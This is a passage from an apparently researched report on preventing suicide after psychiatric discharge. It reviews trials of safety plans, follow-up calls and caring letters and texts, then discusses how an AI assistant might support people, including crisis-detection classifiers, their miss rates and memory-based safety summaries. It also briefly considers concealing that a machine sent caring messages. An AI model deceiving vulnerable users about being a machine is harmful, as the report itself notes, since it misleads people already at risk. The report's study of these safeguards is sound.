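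The same trial did not increase the share of people who went the year without a suicide event, which was 45.3% in the intervention group and 46.6% in the comparison group. The benefit came from people who would otherwise have had many events. In the comparison group, 27 of 313 people had ten or more events, compared with 12 of 342 in the intervention group. A few dozen people therefore account for much of the overall reduction, although it held up when the researchers capped the most extreme counts. A plan and calls may be better at interrupting a series of crises than at preventing another crisis altogether.

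Release from jail differs in many ways from discharge from a psychiatric hospital, but the people involved overlap. Of those followed, 72% had been in a psychiatric hospital at some point, and 89% had attempted suicide.

Reviews of adult studies are generally favourable. *Association of Suicide Prevention Interventions With Subsequent Suicide Attempts* (Doupnik et al., 2020) pooled 14 studies of brief interventions in emergency departments and similar settings. The interventions included safety planning, follow-up contacts and help with arranging care. Patients who received one had 0.69 times the odds of a later suicide attempt (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and about three times the odds of connecting with follow-up care. This result supports offering some brief help, but it is weak evidence about safety planning in particular. For safety planning in adults, the 2025 review cites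 a relative risk of suicidal behaviour of 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80), almost the same ratio as in the VA study.

Pooled studies of young people show no clear effect of safety planning on suicide attempts. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (2025) found ten studies with 1,002 adolescents in total, and five of the studies were suitable for pooling. The relative risk of a suicide attempt after safety planning was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 8.88, which is compatible with anything from an 88% reduction in attempts to almost nine times as many. The evidence doesn't support safety planning as a standalone treatment for adolescents, as the review concludes, but the interval is too wide to show that plans don't work.

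### The plan or the calls

Most of these programmes delivered the plan and the calls together, so their results don't show the separate effect of each. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) also say in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* that it is unclear which components of brief interventions work best.

The calls appear to matter. In ED-SAFE, only 37.4% of the patients who completed a first call said they had received a written plan in the emergency department, yet attempts fell. Miller and colleagues suggest that voicemails and letters may have helped by expressing concern, even when nobody picked up. But the callers also discussed safety planning, so some patients may have got the substance of a plan by phone.

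A trial with adolescents comes closer to separating the two. In *Reduction of Postdischarge Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents Through a Telephone-Based Intervention*, staff assigned 142 patients leaving a psychiatric hospital to six calls over 90 days or one call on day 90. The calls in both groups included a review of the safety plan, so the main difference was how often and how early someone called. Suicidal behaviour occurred in 6% of the group with six calls and 17% of the group with one call.

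Those percentages represent four and 12 patients, and staff alternated assignment by discharge date instead of fully randomising it. Still, frequent calls gave the first group more chances to report suicidal behaviour, which would tend to hide a benefit. The calls don't seem to have worked by getting patients to treatment, because 81% of each group attended their first therapy appointment. But among the minority who answered a question about their confidence in using the plan, confidence averaged 95% after six calls and 74% after one, so calls may help partly by keeping the plan usable.

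Evidence for the plan also comes from ED-SAFE 2, in which eight emergency departments improved their screening and safety planning at staggered times. The 2025 review reports that suicides and suicide-related health care visits fell by 43%. The improvements were to care in the department itself, so a long programme of calls can't explain the fall. The plan is a more likely cause than the screening, because the first ED-SAFE found no benefit from screening alone.

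*Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 review, concludes that safety planning seems to work better as part of a wider programme than on its own. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on comparing different studies. Programmes with more components also tend to have more staff and money, and their patients may differ too.

Measuring the mechanism has not settled the matter either. Weinstock and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from greater use of treatment, better ways of coping with suicidal urges or a stronger sense of belonging. None of the three explained as much as 10% of the reduction in suicide events, and greater use of treatment explained none of it. This is surprising for anyone who sees the calls mainly as a way to get people into treatment.

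Separating the effects of the plan and the calls would require a trial with four groups: usual care, a plan, calls, and both. Suppose the plan and the calls each accounted for half of the VA effect. The rate of suicidal behaviour would then be 4.16% with a plan alone and 3.03% with a plan and calls. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 4,250 patients in each of those two groups, far more than any trial described here has had. Until someone runs such a trial, it is sensible to offer both rather than assume that either would work as well alone.

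### Apps and language models

Several phone apps store safety plans. One of them, BRITE, was originally designed for adolescents in hospital and is meant for people who have already made a plan with a clinician. They can open the plan at any time, update it, and add photographs and phone numbers. The app also prompts them to rate their mood each day and suggests ways to cope with distress.

In *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students*, Meza, Asarnow and colleagues (2026) showed a prototype to 20 students, and 18 described it as helpful. But the students tried it on a study tablet during an interview, so their answers can't show whether anyone would open it in a crisis. Meza and colleagues acknowledge that low use has been a problem in earlier trials of digital tools, and adding human contact seems to increase use.

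In a trial of BlueIce, another app for young people, nearly three-quarters of participants harmed themselves less after 12 weeks. The trial had no comparison group, so regression to the mean could account for much of the improvement.

Language models have so far had a narrower role, checking plans that people have already written. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* (2026) compared how three models scored 266 anonymised plans from clinics in New York. The models rated warning signs, ways of coping alone, steps to make the home safer, and the reasons for living that some versions of the plan include. Llama 3 and o3-mini outperformed GPT-4, and the best scoring method differed between parts of the plan. All three models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

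The purpose was to give clinicians feedback on their plans, which they rarely get. Good plans are complete, personal and specific. For example, "call Anna" is more useful at two in the morning than "contact a friend". A model could flag the vague entry and prompt for a name. If it wrote the coping strategies itself, the plan might score well, but it would no longer be in the patient's own words, and the patient might not intend to follow it.

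### What an assistant could take on

None of these trials tested a general-purpose assistant, so the following is extrapolation. An assistant could most easily help by keeping the plan at hand. A user could share the plan they made in hospital, and an assistant with memory could bring it up when the user describes one of their warning signs. That would offer more than a crisis line number, which is only one line in step 5 of the plan. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* treats a hotline listing as insufficient because each part of a safety plan has a separate function.

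An assistant could also guide the user through the plan. Four of the veterans had been too distressed to use theirs, and reading a page of options is hard in that state. The user may find it easier to answer one short question at a time, such as "Have you tried the walk?" or "Is your cousin at home tonight?" The assistant should use the entries as the user wrote them and move on when a step doesn't help. If the user may be in immediate danger, it should go straight to emergency help.

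Plans also go out of date when a friend moves away, a clinic changes its number, or a way of coping turns out to make things worse. Twenty of the 100 veterans had updated their plans, most often the social contacts. An assistant could note such changes as they come up and help the user list them for the next appointment. It could also ask whether anyone has helped to make the home safer, since this step is easily forgotten. The clinician and patient should still make larger revisions together, because some changes, such as removing every person from the plan, could be a sign of danger.

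Judging that danger is the part of the call that an assistant could not take over. A caller in the VA programme had training, weekly supervision and a senior colleague to contact. An assistant may see only a few lines of text from someone who can end the conversation at any moment. In the Swedish study, even doctors who had met their patients missed most of those who later died by suicide. An assistant should still respond to signs of danger, but their absence from a conversation is no evidence that the user is safe.

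Recognising danger is also of limited use without a way to act on it. ED-SAFE's interviewers could connect a patient to a crisis line immediately, and VA staff making follow-up calls could contact the emergency services themselves. If an assistant can only recommend a call, the person has to make it at a time when they may be least able to.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that people can deteriorate over days or weeks of talking to a chatbot, for example by sleeping less and withdrawing from others, even if it never gives an overtly unsafe reply. A safety plan is supposed to move someone from coping alone in step 2 to contacting the people named in steps 3 to 5. An assistant could help someone through step 2 well every night for a month while none of those people know that anything is wrong.

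## Caring contacts and what the trials show

Safety plans and follow-up calls can only help patients who take part, and many people refuse further care after discharge or soon drop out. Caring contacts, which are brief messages of concern that require nothing of the recipient, can still reach them. Jerome Motto, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, devised the method. The Mental Elf's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, a commentary on recent research, traces his idea partly to letters that helped him feel remembered while he was serving in the Second World War.

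### Motto's letters

Between 1969 and 1974, Motto's team identified 3,005 people in nine psychiatric inpatient facilities who had been depressed or suicidal on admission. A researcher interviewed each of them for two to four hours. Thirty days after discharge, 1,939 were still in treatment, 843 had declined it or dropped out, and the other 223 had died, could not be found or did not respond. The team randomly assigned the 843 to receive letters (389 people) or no further contact (454). Motto and Bostrom (2001) report the results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*.

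Each letter came from the researcher who had interviewed the patient. A typical one mentioned that some time had passed since the hospital stay, said "we hope things are going well for you", and welcomed a note if the patient wished to send one. Staff typed each letter individually, varied the wording, and responded to anything the patient had written back. They avoided suggesting that they wanted information or action. Patients were sent 24 letters in all, monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for another four years.

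The table shows the total number of suicides in each group by the end of selected years.

| Years since discharge | Letters (389 people) | No letters (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 5 | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 10 | 19 (4.9%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| 14 | 23 (5.9%) | 26 (5.7%) |
| 15 | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

After two years, seven people who received letters had died by suicide, about half the 14 or so deaths expected at the rate of the group that received none. The gap began to narrow while the letters were still arriving. In years three to five, the letters group had eight suicides and the other group had five, and by year 14 the gap had gone. Motto and Bostrom suggest that the protection weakened as the letters became less frequent. The letters may also have delayed some deaths without preventing them, and with numbers this small, chance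 could explain much of the pattern.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the trial's reputation would lead readers to expect. The two-year difference had a p-value of 0.043 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.086, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Over all five years of letters, the difference was not significant on either test.

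The split between the groups, 389 to 454, is also slightly odd. If each patient had an equal chance of joining either group, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, and Motto and Bostrom don't explain it. They counted everyone "contacted at all" as part of the letters group. If they left out people whom no letter reached, the comparison would favour the letters, because people who can't be reached may be at unusually high risk. Of the 223 patients outside the main comparison, 15.7% died by suicide within five years, although that group included people who had died in the first 30 days.

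The trial offers no direct evidence about the weeks just after discharge, when the suicide rate is highest. The team waited 30 days to see who had stayed in treatment before sending the first letter. Later programmes have started sooner, some on the first day.

Only 11 of the 389 recipients asked the team to stop sending letters, and about a quarter wrote back with thanks or other positive comments. "I thought that when a patient left the hospital your concern ended there," one replied. A few patients or their relatives later asked the letter writer to help them get back into care. They had been embarrassed about refusing it earlier, or had not known how to return.

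### From postcards to texts

Individually typed letters take a lot of staff time. *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt* describes how later researchers moved to postcards, then emails and text messages. Some also changed the messages' content, so trials under the same name have tested rather different interventions.

In the best-known postcard trial, Carter and colleagues in Australia sent people eight cards with fixed wording in the year after they had come to hospital for self-harm. Those who received the cards had less repeat suicidal behaviour. Beautrais and colleagues then tried postcards in New Zealand and found no significant reduction in repeat self-harm.

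*Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) reports a third trial, of 761 people who had recently attempted suicide. All of them were offered about three months of support from a case manager, and half then received a single card listing their own coping strategies and places to get help. The card was therefore closer to a pocket safety plan than to one of Motto's letters. Over six months, it had no clear effect on further attempts (hazard ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.29). A hazard ratio below 1 means that attempts occurred less often or later in the group that got the card.

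The postcard appeared much more effective when Chen and colleagues counted only the people who had read it. The hazard ratio was 0.39, which would mean that reading the card cut the rate of further attempts by 61%. But half of the people who hadn't read the card had attempted suicide before the episode that brought them into the study, compared with about a third of those who had read it. Chen and colleagues warn that people who open their post may simply be doing better. The same problem would affect any comparison between users who reply to an assistant's messages and users who ignore them.

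The main trial of text messages is *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel* (2019), by Katherine Comtois and colleagues. They randomised 658 US soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide to standard care alone or standard care plus 11 texts over a year. The first text came on day one, the second after a week, and eight more at growing intervals, with another on the recipient's birthday. The sender was a clinician who had met each participant at the start of the study, according to *Military Continuity Project (MCP)* from MSRC, a research consortium on military suicide.

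The texts had no significant effect on either primary outcome, current suicidal ideation or incidents serious enough to lead to hospitalisation or medical evacuation. Among the secondary outcomes, however, fewer recipients had any suicidal thoughts during the year (79.6% against 87.7%), and fewer attempted suicide (9.0% against 14.9%). If the texts caused the difference in attempts, a series of 11 messages prevented one recipient in 17 from attempting suicide.

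The trial is encouraging, but it cannot show by itself that texts prevent suicide attempts. The p-value for each difference was 0.03, and a trial that tests several outcomes is more likely to find a difference by chance. The researchers also couldn't assess 196 participants at 12 months, and the groups differed by only 13 people who had attempted suicide, so a modest difference between the missing people in each group could have removed the result. Still, attempts matter more to patients than a score for current ideation, and an effect on attempts would be consistent with the Australian postcard results.

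### The Veterans Crisis Line letters

The largest study of caring contacts found no sign that they reduce suicide attempts, but its design makes that result easy to misread. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) studied a programme for US veterans who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line. Each veteran received nine cards over a year, starting one month after they contacted the line. Each came with a second card listing the crisis line's number and online mental health resources.

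The researchers randomly assigned about half of the veterans to get cards signed by a clinician and half to get cards signed by a fellow veteran. The recipients had met neither signer. In the year after their call, 7.4% of those who got cards from a veteran attempted suicide, compared with 7.6% of those who got cards from a clinician. Use of care was also almost identical. Because the comparison included 94,310 people, it is strong evidence that it makes little difference which of these two strangers signs the cards.

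No veterans were randomly assigned to go without cards. To estimate the cards' effect, Reger and colleagues compared recipients with veterans who had called the crisis line before the programme began or had not given it enough information to be identified. The comparison is mainly historical, and the pandemic began only a few months before the first cards went out.

| Outcome within a year | Cards | No cards | Adjusted hazard ratio |
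|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 7.7% | 7.8% | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09) |
| Outpatient mental health care | 70.9% | 75.1% | 1.19 (1.17 to 1.22) |
| Inpatient mental health care | 10.9% | 12.2% | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) |

In the last two rows, a smaller share of recipients used mental health care, yet a hazard ratio above 1 means that they were more likely to use it at any given time. The two results differ mostly because the groups started at different levels of care use. In the year before the call, 58.5% of recipients had used outpatient mental health care, compared with 64.9% of the others. After the call, the gap shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 4.2. Once the researchers adjusted for earlier care and many other differences, the cards were associated with more care.

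That adjustment may not be enough. A gap in earlier care could narrow without any cards, because a crisis prompts untreated people to seek treatment. Clinics' opening hours, remote appointments and veterans' willingness to attend also changed during the pandemic. Reger and colleagues had planned to compare trends over time, which might have dealt with some of this, but the two groups' earlier trends were too different for that method. The cards may well have led some veterans to seek care, as several told interviewers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

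The result for attempts has the same weakness. Taken at face value, its confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 5%, which is far smaller than the estimate from Comtois's trial. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because veterans who use more VA care have more chances to have an attempt recorded. That could hide a small benefit, but the bias would have to be large to explain the difference between the two studies.

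It's more likely that the two programmes worked differently. The soldiers heard from a clinician they had met, while the veterans got cards from a stranger. Timing is a less convincing explanation, because both programmes sent most of their messages in the first few months. If the cards did increase the use of care, the extra care did not visibly reduce attempts within the year. The 2011 emergency department trial for young patients had a similar result, with better attendance but no clear clinical benefit.

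### Pooled results and unfinished comparisons

*Caring contacts for suicide prevention* (Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, 2023) pooled six randomised trials that followed Motto's approach, with 6,218 participants in four countries. Recipients were less likely to attempt suicide in the first year. The results for deaths, and for emergency visits and hospital stays, were compatible with either an increase or a decrease. Reger and colleagues note that the protection against attempts was no longer evident at two years. This is consistent with Motto's trial, where the effect also faded, though that trial measured deaths.

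Homan's 2026 review is larger but less relevant to caring contacts. It covers 36 trials of brief therapies, calls, cards and other short interventions for adults who had attempted suicide. Across the 23 trials that reported on further attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower after an intervention (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Correcting for studies that may be missing weakened the odds ratio to 0.84, which was not statistically significant, but Homan and colleagues consider the correction unreliable when trials vary this much.

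The Mental Elf's commentary describes the benefit as strongest for brief psychotherapies. That holds for suicidal thoughts, where the therapies had a small but significant effect, but the therapies alone showed no clear reduction in further attempts (odds ratio 0.75, confidence interval 0.49 to 1.14). Homan and colleagues did not pool results separately for letters, postcards and calls, even though 11 of their trials tested such contact. They also left out Motto's and Comtois's trials, presumably because those included people who had never attempted suicide. Their headline figure therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a caring text.

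Two trials in Idaho should help fill the gap. The first is St. Luke's Health System's *Suicide Prevention Among Recipients of Care (SPARC)*, which enrolled 1,520 people aged 12 and over in emergency departments and primary care clinics. Everyone received a safety plan or, if their risk was low, a plan for connection and support. A suicide prevention hotline then followed up with either structured phone calls or caring texts and emails. According to the trial's protocol, by McCue, Comtois and others, nobody had previously compared the two. Because both groups receive follow-up, the trial can test which works better but not how much either adds to a plan alone.

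The second trial, St. Luke's Health System's *Comparing Suicide Prevention Interventions to Guide Follow-up Care*, known as SPRING, enrolled 854 people. One group receives 25 texts that occasionally invite a reply, and a person answers each reply individually. Another group receives 25 texts but cannot reply because the system blocks incoming messages. The third gets the best usual care without the texts. AFSP, which funds the trial, reports in *Effectiveness of Two-Way Caring Texts vs One-Way Caring Texts vs Usual Care* that the researchers expect both kinds of text to work better than usual care, and two-way texts to work better than one-way texts.

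SPARC is complete, and St. Luke's Health System lists SPRING as active but no longer recruiting. The main results of both trials appear to be unpublished. On its research page, *Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Research*, the health system mentions published trial results only for a related study of patients and health workers in distress.

### Why a short message might help

Motto thought that suicidal people are often isolated and that regular contact from someone concerned about them would make them feel connected. He also thought that this person had to initiate the contact and demand nothing in return. The replies he received fit this idea, as do more recent ones. Translational Science Benefits' *Caring Contacts to Prevent Youth Suicide after an Emergency Department Visit* quotes a recipient who was grateful to the sender "for taking the time to recognize that I exist". But a message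 can please the recipient without preventing a suicide, and people who write back may have been the easiest to reach.

Part of this account is about being remembered by a particular person. In *Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour*, Ng, Diamond and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven people in New Zealand who had received texts after a suicide attempt. The recipients described feeling "held in mind", but generally could not recall what the messages said. If being remembered is what helps, a message from someone the patient has met should help more than one from a stranger. The trial results tend to fit this, since recipients had met the senders in the Motto and Comtois trials but not in Reger's, though the trials also differed in many other ways.

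An assistant would be a poor substitute for a person on this theory. It could store the date of someone's discharge and mention it a month later, but nobody would have been thinking about them in the meantime. One of Motto's patients called his correspondent "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and concluded that the interest must be sincere. The persistence was convincing because it took a person time and effort. Software can send any number of messages with almost no effort, so a recipient who knows the sender is a machine has little reason to draw the same conclusion. Hiding that the sender is a machine might preserve the effect for a while, but it would deceive someone who is already vulnerable.

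Belonging is a related but broader idea. Recipients may feel part of a community, or feel that their life matters to others, without caring who wrote the message. Many of the veterans could not remember who had signed their cards, yet described in detail how the cards made them feel. Some of the New Zealand texts used Māori words, and even recipients who weren't Māori said this helped them feel that they belonged. A machine could perhaps send such messages with little loss of effect if it was truly writing on behalf of a hospital or veterans' organisation. An AI company would find it harder to claim such a connection with someone it had never treated. However, cards from a fellow veteran did no better than cards from a clinician, which suggests that shared identity doesn't matter a great deal.

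The most practical theory is that messages remind people that help exists. A card on the fridge keeps the crisis line's number in view, and a friendly letter makes it less awkward to return to a clinic after missing several appointments. On this theory, the sender hardly matters, so an assistant should do about as well as a person if its information is correct and well timed. It might do better, because it could answer questions immediately.

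If caring contacts work as reminders, recipients should use more mental health care. Reger's adjusted results fit that prediction, and Motto's letter writers sometimes helped people return to treatment. But Homan and colleagues found no reliable increase in contact with mental health services across six trials, and the benefit in the jail trial did not come from greater use of treatment. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* names social support and knowledge about suicide prevention as the most common explanations for how brief contact works, but finds that researchers have described the mechanisms poorly.

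A fourth possibility is that it helps to have someone who can answer. Motto's patients could write back and get a reply, and a few did so in a new crisis. An assistant can reply faster than any hospital, but the person sending the letters could also phone a clinic and get a patient seen. The New Zealand recipients understood that nobody expected a reply and still felt supported, so the ability to reply may not be essential, which SPRING tests directly.

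### Whether anyone has tested a machine as the sender

No published trial appears to have compared caring messages from a person with the same messages from a machine. Even with human senders, nobody has formally tested researchers' common assumption that the messages work by creating a sense of connection, as Wright, Evanson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*.

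Their own trial is designed to do so. It planned to enrol 510 stressed or distressed US veterans and service members, including people who are not suicidal. One group receives 13 messages over a year, another answers short questions on their phones, and a third does both. The questions come three times a day for one week each month and cover participants' wish to live and to die, whether they feel trapped, and whether they feel that they matter to others. Some messages arrive during those weeks, so the researchers can see whether the answers change in the following hours. They expect to publish in winter 2027.

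The trial won't provide much evidence about machines, because Wright and colleagues treat a human sender as part of the method. Software helps schedule the texts, but staff choose them and write every reply. The team also varies the time of day it sends the messages so that they don't seem mechanical.

The closest evidence on AI is a small interview study. Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, interviewed ten people aged 13 to 28 with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The researchers asked how they would feel if an AI system used a template and their clinical information to write the messages, and their care team approved each one. Most disliked the idea. One compared it to learning that a teacher had used AI to write a school recommendation, which had "hurt a little bit". Several wanted AI-written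 messages to be clearly labelled. A few were more positive because AI could respond faster, and some found it more acceptable if their clinician had approved the message.

Participants were reacting to a hypothetical message with a clinician behind it. People may respond differently to a real one on a bad evening, and some already tell assistants things they have told nobody else. The interviews also raise a problem for the reminder theory, which implies that the sender shouldn't matter. One participant said that after they reported suicidal thoughts in a survey, they got an automatic reply with a number to call, and found it unhelpful because it felt automated. People may not call even a correct number if they take the message as a sign that nobody has read their answer.

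Yi and colleagues plan to test a prototype, first for usability and acceptability. Before then, SPRING's one-way texts may offer a better clue to whether messages from a machine could help. They are standardised, recipients cannot reply, and one example includes the words "we do not personally know each other". If they prevent suicidal behaviour about as well as the two-way texts, a personal exchange is probably not essential, and the case for trying machine senders would be much stronger. But the recipients will still know that people at a health system decided to write to them. Only a trial that tells participants plainly that a machine is the sender can settle whether the messages would help without that knowledge.

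## How an assistant can know that a crisis has happened

Unlike a hospital that sends caring texts, an assistant has no list of who was discharged and when. It can learn of a crisis only from the conversation, its memory, records the user has linked, or a message from someone else, and the most common case is probably that none of these mentions one. Someone may call a crisis line, spend a night in an emergency department, or spend two weeks on a ward without ever telling the assistant. The only sign in their chat history may be a two-week gap in messages, which could also be explained by a holiday.

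Software that looks for signs of crisis in text can't help if the person has written nothing that shows them. Some people will mention the crisis eventually, but perhaps too late. Many start using a chatbot for everyday tasks and confide in it only once they trust it, as Min, Chandra and colleagues note in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026). A person who opens an account the day after discharge might ask only about recipes and train times during the week when the risk is highest.

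### When the user says so

The best source is a plain statement from the user, such as "I got home from the psychiatric ward on Monday." It gives both the fact and the date, and the user has chosen to share it. People are often less exact, and "when I was in hospital" could mean last week or years ago, for a suicidal crisis or a broken leg. A short question, such as "When did you get home?", usually clears this up.

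Models can usually tell past crises from current ones. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts. Mental health professionals had labeled the posts by type of crisis, including suicidal ideation, self-harm and domestic violence, and marked each crisis as ongoing or past. The best model got every label right on 82% of the posts, and a majority vote of three models reached 84.5%. Newer models may well do better.

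Even a perfect score would not show when someone was discharged, because "past" covers both last week and ten years ago. The professionals also found the distinction hard. In an early round of 60 posts, they agreed no better than chance on past suicidal ideation and past self-harm by one standard measure, although that measure is unreliable for labels this rare.

A statement may also be about someone other than the user. A worried sister might write "He came home from the ward today," and a novelist might describe a character's discharge in the first person. Byun and colleagues labelled only the poster's own experiences, so their results are little help in estimating how often a model would mistake a brother's crisis for the user's.

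### Hints within a conversation

Some users never mention the hospital but refer to a new medication, sick leave, or how strange it feels to be back in their own bed. OpenAI has explicitly included indirect signs of suicide risk in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, according to its October 2025 release.

Users can hint at a crisis in very personal ways. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colours for how close they were to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, a separate safety classifier missed the warning, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A program that checks messages for explicit references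 to suicide would probably have missed it too.

Companies have published several measurements of how well such detectors work. The table gives the detectors' sensitivity (the share of real cases they flag) and specificity (the share of other cases they do not flag).

| Detector | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's crisis filter | Verily's own data | 99% | 99.2% |
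| Verily's crisis filter | Data from NVIDIA | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| The model used to audit Ash | 600 random real conversations | 100% | 99.2% |
| Sword Health's system | Self-harm in simulated conversations | 91% | 100% |
| Sword Health's system | Posts from CRADLE Bench | 88% | 94% |

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports results for a filter from Verily, a health technology company. The filter wrongly flagged about 1 in 125 non-crisis messages in Verily's own data and 1 in 7 in data from elsewhere. The second result is a better guide to how a detector might perform on conversations its makers did not anticipate.

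The Ash figures are unusually valuable because they come from real use, but the perfect sensitivity rests on only six cases, and the true figure could be as low as 54%. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, and every user in the audit had agreed to share their data. In the 20,000 conversations audited, Ash's separate safety classifier, which runs during conversations, missed 80 that clinicians confirmed involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of those, so the two safeguards together missed three of the cases the audit found.

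Sword Health, another digital health company, checks for risk in two stages. A small classifier reads each message along with the earlier conversation, and a slower reasoning model then checks anything it flags. If the second model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for responding. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) found that the system detected risk much better in whole conversations than in single messages, where it detected 57% of the messages that showed any kind of risk. This is partly because psychologists themselves disagree about when a conversation becomes risky. But in about a fifth of the risky conversations, the system first flagged risk at least two turns after the psychologists did.

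Sword Health's second stage also removes what Areias and colleagues call "reflective disclosure of past events" when there are no signs of current risk. This suits an alarm, since someone calmly describing a hospital stay doesn't need an emergency response. But if the stay ended last week, the alarm discards the most useful fact in the conversation. All these detectors look for a crisis or current risk, and no published test appears to have measured how well any of them identifies a recent discharge.

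### Why most guesses would be wrong

Suppose that 1 user in 2,000 left hospital after a psychiatric crisis in the past month, and that a detector of recent discharge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. All three numbers are assumed for illustration. Among 200,000 users, 100 have recently been discharged, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 199,900, which is 1,999 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore

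90 / (90 + 1,999) ≈ 0.043, or about 4%.

The detector is right about 99% of users overall, but it is wrong about 96% of the people it flags because so few users have been discharged. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 1 in about 2,200 of the users who had not been discharged. Clinical risk prediction has the same limit because the events it predicts are also rare.

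The next table shows what happens when the assumptions change. The third row borrows the accuracy of Verily's filter on outside data.

| Users checked | Assumed share recently discharged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 99% | 4% |
| Everyone | 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 31% |
| Everyone | 1 in 2,000 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 0.3% |
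| Only people discussing their mental health | 1 in 100 | 90% | 99% | 48% |

The last row resembles the Ash audit, in which about 1% of the 600 random conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model flagged 11 conversations, and six were real cases. With the same accuracy and a base rate of 1 in 2,000, only about 6% of its flags would have been right.

How an assistant should respond to a flag depends on how much harm the response would do if the flag were wrong. If about 4% of flags are correct, there are about 22 mistaken flags for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps each discharged user at least 22 times as much as it harms each user flagged by mistake. Mentioning "your hospital stay" to people who have never had one fails that test, as does refusing to answer ordinary questions. Being a little more patient or using a gentler tone passes easily,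 because it does almost no harm when the flag is wrong.

Asking the user is usually better than relying on a detector, because the answer is likely to be more reliable and may include the date. If someone says they have been struggling since they "got back", the assistant can ask what they came back from. An assistant should not ask every user about a crisis, but the question is natural once the user has brought up their distress. A detector's guesses are also more accurate among those users. Some people will not want to say, so a "no" does not prove that there was no crisis.

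### Memory of earlier conversations

Memory lets a user mention a discharge once and not have to explain it again. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It could therefore learn of a psychiatric appointment from a confirmation email, even if the user has never mentioned the appointment in a chat.

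ChatGPT's memory also doesn't keep every detail, and the software selects what is relevant to each reply. It may recall the user's dog but omit the date they left hospital. Users can make ChatGPT more likely to take the discharge into account by putting the date in their custom instructions. Memory doesn't help if the person has turned it off, switched to another company's assistant or opened a new account.

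For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, but ChatGPT sent no parental alerts. The testers received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history, although OpenAI has not published the rule. If the institute is right, a teenager who starts using ChatGPT after a crisis would be among the least likely to trigger an alert.

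### OpenAI's safety summaries

Ordinary memory may miss signs of danger, so OpenAI has built a separate system to carry them between conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, temporary, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses a note in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It might then refuse to give dangerous details in answer to a question that would have looked harmless on its own, try to calm the situation, or suggest a safer alternative.

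The notes expire, but OpenAI doesn't say how soon. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the model should write a note, how much earlier context to include, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The system is separate from ordinary memory, so turning memory off does not disable it. Even in a temporary chat, which creates no memories, ChatGPT may use safety-relevant information from earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

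In OpenAI's internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the warning signs were spread across conversations. Within a single long conversation, the related updates raised safe responses by 50%. These are large improvements on deliberately difficult cases, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 40% to about 56%, leaving 44% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to about 83%, leaving 17% unsafe.

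OpenAI also had the summaries scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contained a small error, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth got the lowest possible score. These possibilities carry very different risks for a user when the assistant's later replies depend on the summary.

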